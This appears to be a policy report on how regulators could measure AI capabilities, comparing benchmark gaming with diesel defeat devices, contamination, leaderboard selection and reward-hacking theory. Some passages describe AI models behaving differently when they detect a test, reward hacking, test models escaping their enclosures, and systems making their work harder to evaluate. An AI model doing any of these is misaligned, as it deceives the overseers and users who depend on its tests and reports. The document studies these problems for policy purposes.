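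In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the post's full title.

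Dangerous abilities are hard to measure partly because testers run out of hard tasks. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, its results no longer show the limit of its abilities. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of the task length one model could handle ranged from 5 to 66 hours of human work. Regulators could not tell from that range whether the model had crossed a legal threshold of 40 hours. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current rate of progress, the new tasks might be too easy within a year.

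Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people who set the times were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a measured horizon of 27 hours, the true figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At METR's rate of doubling, an error that large equals more than four months of progress.

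On this evidence, a regulator could measure the growth of capabilities more reliably than their level, which helps the case for a ceiling on growth. But ErnestScribbler notes that stronger experts may have done the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and that only METR has the data to check this.

Growth inside a company is harder to measure. A separate METR report in November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed, before publication, most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A government enforcing a limit on growth would need the power to see that evidence.

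Scores on checkable tasks may also poorly predict performance on other work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged between its original tasks and real ones. A computer scored every task, no other agents were involved, and mistakes rarely had consequences. These differences matter in a cyberattack, where defenders respond and one mistake can set off an alarm.

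Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend in METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than that trend would predict. So the test scores may overstate the danger. This offers regulators little reassurance, because a criminal gang can profit from a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, even though such a model would be too unreliable for office work.

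Tests of safety itself are in worse condition. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by the risks it covers, how it expresses risk and how it connects its score to the world:

| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Covers only risks that researchers already know well | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-fail rate | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges instead of longer conversations | 143 |
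| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Distinguishes more severe harms from less severe ones | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for its severity levels | 14 |

The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Many of the benchmarks concern bias or toxic language, so the review is weaker evidence about tests of hacking skill. But a pass-fail rate is a poor basis for any threshold meant to prevent disasters if an insult and a working weapon design each count as one failure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns regulators that a model approved on a worn-out benchmark may have quite different capabilities and risks from those its score implies.

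### Waiting for the harm itself

A government could avoid many of these problems by measuring harm after it happens. If developers had to pay for the damage their models cause, they would have a reason to prevent it by whatever method worked best, and nobody would have to agree on a test beforehand.

Measuring dangerous outcomes in advance is practical for harms that are common and have a known price. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply the model's failure rate in tests (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to get around its safeguards (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $14,000 a year, but it could be hundreds of times higher for a much larger platform or with much higher damages. They could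 make this estimate because courts have a long record of copyright cases.

Liability works badly for losses that no company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $2 billion a year would cost far less than the damage it was expected to prevent, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of what insurers could pay, but insurers would need the same tests as the regulator to estimate the risk and set a premium.

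Legislators may also limit liability deliberately. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill under which frontier developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic backed a competing bill. A $1 billion limit would remove liability for many disasters that the largest developers could afford to pay for, so it would weaken their incentive to prevent disasters even where liability still provides one.

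Incident reports don't depend on a company's ability to pay, and they can reveal near misses, but someone has to write them honestly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. The paper also warns against treating a lack of recorded incidents as evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The 3/*n* formula is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation shows that nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. Casper and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass laws that produce it, such as reporting duties, rather than to wait.

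According to CNA, Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 sets its threshold at an imminent risk that biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade their developer's control will cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act against smaller harms, or against AI-powered fraud of any size.

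Anyone can understand these figures, but the court has to apply them before the damage occurs. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the number of attackers, the strength of the defences and the cost of an attack, which are the least certain parts of the forecast. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction, a forecast of $1 billion means between about $80 million and $12 billion. The evaluator would also have to decide which losses to add together. A model that helped criminals carry out 2,000 attacks costing $1 million each would do $2 billion in damage, and press accounts of the draft don't say whether that would count as one risk.

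The word "imminent" makes this harder. Anthropic's June framework defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", which an evaluator could show much sooner than an imminent one. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* points out that none of the recent incidents, which include test models escaping their enclosures and attackers using AI for espionage, caused damage on the scale of the bill's limits. A developer could cite that record in court as evidence that no catastrophe was imminent, as people at NASA could have done after nine flights. A capability threshold would let the government act earlier, but it would sometimes stop a model that would have done no harm.

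### Evidence that a test predicts harm

The most direct evidence that a test can predict harm would be a record of forecasts. Before each release, testers could use the model's score to forecast publicly how many computer break-ins, for example, investigators will trace to it in its first six months. An outside group could later count them. If models with higher scores were involved in more break-ins, after allowing for how many people used them and how strong their safeguards were, the test would have some predictive value. The forecasts would have to be for new models, because almost any test can be made to fit the old ones.

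Agreement among several tests would not be enough to show that they predict dangerous outcomes. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, for economic benchmarks, checking a test's internal structure and checking its predictions lead to different conclusions. A regulator should care mainly about the predictions.

Some attacks are too serious to wait for, so researchers could have teams try to break into a realistic copy of an electricity company's network, with a randomly chosen half of the teams given the model. If the 40 exercises are a good proxy, models below the threshold should make little difference to the teams' success. If a model failed the exercises but still helped a team of novices get into the control system, the proxy would be wrong, even if many other models had fitted the pattern.

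Testers should also retest old models with new tools. If a model that completed 12 exercises at release can complete 22 one year later, a trigger of 15 was too high for a model that would stay in use. The regulator could use the average gain across many models to decide how large a safety margin to leave.

Forecasts about small crimes may not carry over to blackouts, which require different skills. Studying near misses could help connect the two. If an intruder using an AI model reached a control room before anyone noticed, investigators could work out which steps the model had supplied, and testers could check whether their exercises included those steps.

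## Vehicle emissions: how manufacturers met the test and missed the goal

Carmakers have worked under outcome thresholds since the 1970s, long enough to show how well a test works when companies have a financial stake in passing it. American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that causes smog and breathing problems, a diesel car may emit per mile. The manufacturer chooses how to comply, and can adjust the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or install a device that cleans the exhaust, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains.

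To check compliance, technicians put the car on rollers in a laboratory and run it through a driving cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. For heavy trucks, they test the engine on its own. Because the cycle is fixed, regulators can compare one car with another, and a company can find out whether a design will pass before starting production.

The test's regularity also makes it easy to recognise. The car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, the speed follows a published schedule, and the test ends after a known number of minutes. Once computers controlled engines, an engineer could write software that detected this pattern and used the full emissions controls only when it appeared.

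### The truck engines of the 1990s

A diesel engine that injects its fuel slightly earlier uses less of it but produces more nitrogen oxides. In the 1990s the test for truck engines took 20 minutes and simulated only city driving. Manufacturers programmed their engines to inject late in those conditions, and early once a truck had been cruising for a while. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that this cut fuel use by 4 to 8%. On the highway, the engines emitted up to three times the limit for nitrogen oxides.

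According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), seven companies that together had 95% of the American market had sold about 1.3 million of these diesel engines. In 1998 alone, the engines emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess nitrogen oxides, about a ton per engine and as much as 65 million additional cars would have produced. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. The companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties and to spend over $1 billion in total, mostly on cleaner engines and repairs.

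The seven manufacturers denied breaking the law, arguing that the numerical limits applied only under test conditions. One of them, Caterpillar, had told the EPA in 1978 that "manufacturers have no choice but to design engines to meet whatever test is prescribed."

The EPA said it discovered the problem in 1997, when it retested an engine. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, find it implausible that nobody at the agency knew earlier. They cite a congressional staff report that describes a 1991 meeting where Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials that a competitor's engine changed its timing after running longer than the test. A month later, a programmer told the agency that Detroit Diesel had hired him to write code to defeat the test. Caterpillar helped fund the paper, which is a reason to be wary of its claim that the EPA tacitly approved, but the paper documents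 many warnings. It also suggests that an agency might be slow to act on them because changing the test through the normal procedure would have meant publicly admitting that the old one was inadequate.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen did much the same thing with cars for nearly seven years. Its software detected tests from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and time since the engine started. In some larger engines, a timer matched the length of the test. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the limit, according to Coglianese and Nash. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives the figure as up to 40 times and lists about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States. Some 11 million vehicles worldwide had similar software.

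The EPA's own tests didn't catch this. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that two were Volkswagens and one was a BMW. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

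*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of two Volkswagens using portable instruments. Over five routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Both passed easily in a California laboratory, where one emitted about half the limit and the other less than 40% of it. The road tests began with warm engines, which favored the cars because cold starts normally produce more pollution.

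High emissions on the road don't prove that a company cheated. The BMW generally met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had to investigate further to establish the cause. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. That was 16 months after the university's report.

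### When gaming costs less than improving

A simple model shows why companies with this much freedom end up gaming the test, and what a regulator can do about it. Suppose a company must reach a score of *T* through real improvement, *q*, gaming, *g*, or both, so *q* + *g* = *T*. Real improvement costs *aq*²/2 and gaming costs *bg*²/2, so each further unit of either costs more than the last.

The company spends least when one more unit would cost the same either way, which happens when *aq* = *bg*. Replacing *g* with *T* − *q* gives:

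*q* = *Tb*/(*a* + *b*)

If the required score is 10 and *a* is 4, the company's choice depends on *b*, the cost of gaming:

| Required score (*T*) | Cost of gaming (*b*) | Real improvement (*q*) | Gaming (*g*) | Company's total cost | Cost to a company that refuses to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 160 | 200 |
| 40 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 640 | 3,200 |

When gaming is cheap, four-fifths of the score comes from gaming. A regulator can raise real improvement from 2 units to 8 by making gaming more expensive, through better detection and larger penalties. Raising the required score to 40 would also produce 8 units, but it would cost the company four times as much and would probably ruin an honest competitor. Gaming also grows when real improvement gets harder. If *a* rises to 16 while *b* stays at 1, the company makes only 0.6 units of real improvement.

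Software makes cheating a bigger problem than it is in the model, because copying a cheat into another half a million cars costs almost nothing. A company may therefore decide whether to cheat at all by comparing the total saving with the expected penalty. If cheating saves $300 per car and the company sees a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $3,000 per car to deter cheating.

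The 1998 penalties came to about $64 per engine, and the whole settlement to roughly $800 per engine. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, or about $7,300 per car, though some of that was for customs violations. Buying back and fixing cars cost it billions more. The 1998 settlement evidently did not deter the industry. Cummins, one of the seven companies that settled then, later faced the same accusation over 630,000 pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019, according to Local News Matters.

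### Who gains when companies game the test

Companies can also game a test without secret software. European laboratories measure how much fuel a new car uses, and since the late 2000s carbon limits and car taxes have depended on the result. *Self Regulation, Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016) describes how carmakers paid the laboratories and had considerable freedom in preparing the test car. They could, for instance, fit special tyres that roll more easily.

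Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared each car model's official fuel consumption rating with its actual consumption, using 12 years of records of how much fuel more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought and how far they drove. They found that the gap was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007, when no European policy depended directly on the ratings. It then grew quickly, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models.

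About 65% of the improvement in the ratings after the policies began was false. If a car's official consumption fell from 7 litres per 100 km to 5, the driver would really have saved about 0.7 litres per 100 km. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing reductions across Europe at $1.2 billion a year. They use a cost of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, which implies 30 million tons a year.

The evidence for gaming is the gap between test and on-road fuel use and the timing of its growth, so some of that growth may have another cause. Engines that switch off at traffic lights, for instance, save more fuel in the test than on most real journeys. But car buyers had relied on these ratings for years, including when fuel was expensive, and carmakers had mostly not gamed them. The ratings became unreliable when regulators started to use them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

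Reynaert and Sallee's most surprising result is that buyers can benefit when carmakers game a strict standard, even if the ratings fool them. Without regulation, gaming harms buyers, who pay too much for a car that uses more fuel than they expect. Under a strict standard, honest compliance would lead people to buy cars they like less. Gaming spares them this and keeps prices down, and in the simulations the benefit far outweighs the harm from misleading ratings. Honest carmakers lose, as does everyone who bears the effects of the extra emissions.

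A regulator therefore can't count on customers to punish a company that games a safety test. In the simulations, the standard also roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming while all the others are honest. A fuel tax would largely avoid the problem, because drivers would pay for the fuel they actually burned.

### What the standards achieved anyway

Despite the cheating, diesel engines have become much cleaner. Filters introduced from 2007 cut soot from new American trucks by over 90%, according to *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026). Cooke, who works for an advocacy group that wants strong standards, also reports that a modern truck engine produces 3 to 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per unit of work, which exhaust treatment can reduce to less than 0.2 grams. The limit in 1998 was 4 grams. The cheating engines of the 1990s emitted three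 times their limit, but a truck that did the same under a 0.2-gram limit would still be 85% cleaner than the 1998 limit required.

Europe did worse. By 2017 its limits on nitrogen oxides from cars were 90% below those of 1992, but *Resources*, a magazine from an environmental think tank, cites a study that found average emissions on the road were seven times the new limit. If cars in 1992 kept to their limit on the road, actual emissions had fallen by only about 30%, rather than 90%.

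Some of the remaining pollution comes from engines that don't cheat but run in conditions the tests didn't cover. Cooke notes that trucks near ports and warehouses emitted far more than regulators expected, because at low speeds their exhaust systems were too cold to work properly. American airbags once had a similar problem. Manufacturers designed them to pass a crash test with dummies the size of an average man, and the airbags killed children and small adults in minor accidents. Regulators solved this by adding dummies of other sizes to the test.

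### Road tests and the ban on defeat devices

Regulators made cheating harder by testing under more conditions. The 1998 settlements added a test with 13 steady engine speeds and loads, a limit of about 1.25 times the standard across a wide range of driving, and checks on engines already in use. In 2017, Europe began requiring road tests for new cars, which software can't easily tell from ordinary driving.

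Europe allowed cars to exceed the limit by 110% on the road until 2020 and by 50% after that. Road tests can also miss a cheat that depends on the weather. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes two Mercedes models, approved under earlier rules, whose exhaust controls worked less well outside certain air temperature ranges. In the worst combination of conditions, emissions reached 20 times the limit.

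The other remedy was a ban on defeat devices. American law defines these as anything that senses how a vehicle is running and makes its emission controls less effective in conditions a driver would normally meet. The law allows some exceptions, including one for protecting the engine from damage. Companies must list and justify every such control before they can sell the car.

This ban is a rule about methods, because it forbids a way of designing an engine even if the engine passes every test. A ban on training an AI model against the regulator's own monitor would be similar. Even the classic example of a performance standard needs a rule about methods to work. Without the ban, Volkswagen could have responded to the road tests as the truck manufacturers responded to the EPA, by saying that the limit applied only in the laboratory.

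The ban on defeat devices did little without road tests and enforcement. It was already in force when Volkswagen began cheating, and General Motors had paid $45 million in 1995 over devices in 500,000 Cadillacs. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) found nearly identical bans in American and European law, but Europe had no clear procedure for disclosing the devices or reviewing the excuses for them. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Many carmakers said their devices fell under the ban's exceptions.

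A test of new vehicles also does not cover what owners do to them later. Schaeffer (2025) told Congress that an entire industry removes emission controls from diesel trucks after their sale. Cooke calculates that under the limits due in 2027, 1% of trucks running without working controls could emit about as much as the other 99% combined.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers could cheat a test as Volkswagen did, because a model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Their customers may also benefit from the cheating, if passing honestly would have made the model slower or more expensive. And people who download a model can remove its safeguards, as some truck owners remove their emissions filters.

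Gaming a test is harder to prove with AI models than with cars. A defeat device is code that somebody wrote, so an investigator can look for it. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed about 900 versions of engine-control software and found a potential defeat device in over 400. An AI model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can reliably detect this by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model.

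The American definition of a defeat device may still be useful, because it depends on how the car behaves and doesn't require proof of intent. A similar rule for AI could forbid a developer from releasing a model whose safeguards work worse in normal use than in the test. The regulator would have to define normal use, which is much easier for a car than for the general-purpose models that Coglianese and Crum have in mind.

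The comparison with AI is weakest on how the problem was discovered. A car emits measurable nitrogen oxides whenever its engine runs, so a small team with portable instruments could show within weeks that the official figures were wrong. An AI regulator can detect common failures in a similar way, for instance by checking a sample of real conversations for forbidden answers, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic.

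## How AI test scores are gamed, and what makes gaming harder

Buyers compare AI models by test scores, so developers have had a reason to game the tests for years, and researchers have documented many cases. Nearly all of this evidence concerns commercial rankings. No frontier AI law in the United States or the EU yet makes a model's release depend on reaching a fixed score. Nobody knows how often developers would game a legal test, where both the rewards and the penalties would be greater, but the commercial cases show which kinds of gaming work and how far they can move a score.

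### Training on the test

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well from memory. Researchers call this contamination. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text from all over the internet, where many tests are posted. OpenAI disclosed that several standard tests had ended up in GPT-4's training data, according to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology.

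The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming skill from 2024 to early 2026. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its repair passes checks that it can't see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, explaining why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

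One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it's unclear how much of any model's score came from memory.

The other reason was that many tasks were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), such as checks that required a function name the description never mentioned. The flawed tasks made up 16% of the whole set, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

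Faulty tasks and memorised answers make each other worse. A model that works only from a faulty task's description will fail, but one that has memorised the answer can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its chain of thought included a detail from the project's release notes that the checks required but the description left out.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the rate OpenAI's audit implies. As The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out, a contaminated test can make rivals look better. OpenAI may therefore have had a commercial motive for withdrawing, although its evidence also counted against its own model.

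OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation within months. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that AI-assisted reviewers found 27% of the tasks broken and human engineers found 34% broken. Even by the lower figure, only about 73% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed quite a few broken ones. It may have guessed or memorised the hidden requirements, and some checks were too lenient.

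Contamination doesn't mean that progress is an illusion. In an experiment that Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes, Anthropic had nine models look for 21 known software bugs. It also asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code, to see which ones it could recall. Nine of the bugs were unfamiliar to every model:

| Model | Found, of 9 bugs no model recalled | Found, of the other 12 |
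|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 5 | 10 |

The newest model found 71% of the 21 bugs but only 56% of the ones unfamiliar to it, so memory may have inflated its score. Some of the gap probably has another cause. Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs, yet it also did better on the 12 that were familiar to the newest model, so those 12 may be easier. Most of the improvement from one model to the next looks real.

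### Reporting the best of many versions

A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's.

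*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and keep the weaker scores out of the ranking. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Large developers also received far more of the Arena's data, which they could train on. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed Cohere's model less often than rival models.

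LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that private testing was open to any developer and that its policy on such testing had been public since March 2024. It also objected that the related test showed little about human votes, because it used only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. It said the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a rating came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

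The operators seem mostly right about the size of the effect. If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings differ only by luck, the best rating will be about two standard deviations above the average. LMArena mentions a rating with a margin of error of 27 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points and a gain of about 28. More votes would reduce both the standard deviation and the gain. A gain of 100 points would need a standard deviation of 50, which is too large to be luck unless there are very few votes. If the versions really differ that much, choosing the best one is a real improvement, at least in what Arena voters like. Private testing is still a concern, because a company with 27 attempts can learn a lot about voters' tastes without making its answers more accurate.

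Luck would matter more in a legal test, because a regulator may test a model only once before letting millions of people use it. Suppose the pass mark is 70, a model's true score is 65, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. A single version has about a 5% chance of passing, but if the developer submits 20 equally good versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. A limit of three would reduce the chance of passing to 14%. Retesting the successful version on new questions would work better, since that version would fail the second time in 95% of cases. The Arena's operators planned a similar check for developers that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, marking their scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

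Readers of published results often can't tell how much luck was involved. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI tests, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Scores that are too low

A developer can stay below a trigger simply by testing its model badly. There is little public evidence that any developer has done this on purpose, and few laws yet give developers a reason to, since the main triggers are computing power and revenue. But ordinary research shows that scores depend heavily on the tester.

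In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and none by either of two other methods. When researchers told it which rule each bug violated, it found 20 by reviewing the code. In a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs, telling AI agents how to build and test the software raised their success rate on some of the bugs by 20 points, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). Scores on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its testing software in February 2026.

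If a law set its threshold at 10 of the 21 bugs, Mythos 5 could score above or below it, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether the developer had acted in bad faith or faced a tight deadline. Testing an unfinished version causes the same problem, because the score is accurate for a model that nobody will use. The law would have to specify which version counts and require a new test after substantial further training.

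Faulty tests can also understate a danger. A coding test that rejects correct fixes makes a model look less capable than it is, and OpenAI uses results like these in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. This is the evidence on coding tests most relevant to compliance, although the rules are OpenAI's own.

### Why effort moves to measured qualities

Even an honest developer can end up with a model that games its tests. The newest model in the Northwestern study wrote repairs that stopped the program from crashing for about 90% of the bugs, but only about 61% of its repairs passed the tests written by the software's maintainers. Some repairs just made the program reject any unusual input, which also broke intended features. Developers who reward a model in training whenever the crash stops may unintentionally get more repairs like these.

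*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) explains the mechanism with a theory that economists developed for employees in 1991. In that theory, an employee with several tasks neglects those the boss can't measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides limited computation among the qualities of its work.

Suppose a buyer cares equally about whether code works and whether it is secure, but the training score measures only whether it works. The model has 100 units of effort to divide between the two, and each quality equals the square root of the units spent on it, so the first units help most. The best split for the buyer is 50 units each.

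The actual division depends on λ, the degree to which the score drives the model's behaviour instead of the buyer's real preferences. A measured quality has an effective weight of λ times its weight in the score, plus 1 − λ times its real weight. An unmeasured quality keeps only the second part. If all the original weights are 1, working code still has a weight of 1, but security has a weight of 1 − λ. With square roots, effort is proportional to the square of these weights:

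| λ | Effort on working code | Effort on security | Measured score | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

As λ rises from 0 to 0.9, the score goes up by about 40% while total quality falls by 23%.

Wang and Huang prove a general version of this. They assume that the score has some influence on the model but leaves out something that matters, and that every quality gets some effort. Under those conditions, the unmeasured qualities get no more effort than they should, and usually less, and the overall result is worse than it could be. The proof does not quantify the loss. In the example, the loss is only 5% at a λ of 0.5, and it would be smaller if the same effort improved both qualities.

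They also prove that tests cover a shrinking share of what matters as a model gets more tools, unless spending on tests grows with the square of the number of tools. This is because tools can go wrong in combination. If every tool and every pair of tools needs a check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. A developer that runs five checks per tool would cover 91% of what needs checking with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100.

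In Wang and Huang's model, distortion is worst somewhere between no coverage and full coverage. A score that measures none of the qualities causes no distortion, because every quality loses the same proportion of its weight. Their conclusion that gaming must get worse as coverage falls therefore doesn't follow from what they prove.

They label their most alarming claims as conjectures. They suggest that above some level of capability, a system would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better. Beyond that point, a more capable system could produce worse results for its users, and better tests might not help. The argument depends on an assumption they call plausible but not undeniable, and part of the proof is missing.

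When a regulator runs a test separately, models adapt to it only if the developer then trains on the results or uses them to choose between versions. Issues in Science and Technology describes models as adapting to a test while they take it, which is too strong for tests run this way. A regulator can therefore reduce this adaptation by keeping developers from using its test during development.

### When stricter selection makes things worse

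A very high pass mark can backfire if huge errors in test scores are common enough compared with outstanding models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews mathematical results of this kind on Goodhart's law, which have been proved only for particular families of probability distributions. They include a milder case, in which raising the pass mark becomes useless but not harmful.

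Suppose 1,000 versions of a model have an average true safety of 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The test measures true safety exactly for 995 of them, but the other five get 60 extra points from a loophole. The 100 versions with the highest scores have an average true safety of about 67. The top five are almost certainly the ones with the loophole, and their true safety averages about 50, the same as for five versions chosen at random. If whatever created the loophole also made those versions less safe, their average would be lower than that of a random five.

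Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and they want to limit how far developers optimise their models. This is a judgement, since they also argue that nobody can find out in advance which case applies. Even without knowing this, a regulator can apply the mathematics by examining the highest scorers most closely and giving no extra reward for scores far above the pass mark.

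### Secret and rotating tests

As with car engines, a regulator does better by making gaming harder than by raising the pass mark. The most obvious way to do this for AI is to use questions that developers have never seen. In Anthropic's experiment, the newer models recalled at least 8 of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later.

Good test questions take a lot of work to write and check. SWE-bench Verified took the work of 93 software developers, with three reviewers for every task, and at least 16% of its tasks were still faulty. A regulator would also need new questions all the time. Ulurmak and Kurban report that among 60 widely used tests, 43% of those less than two years old no longer separated the best models well. Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Repeating a few old questions in each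 new test would help, but old questions are the most likely to have leaked.

Secrecy also conflicts with a developer's right to know the standard it has to meet. A company that fails a secret test could lose billions of dollars without being able to check whether the questions were fair. Test questions can be faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose description asked for a single space while the hidden check expected two. OpenAI could find such errors because the tasks were public. Public access also allowed a separate audit of the whole test in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post that judges 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

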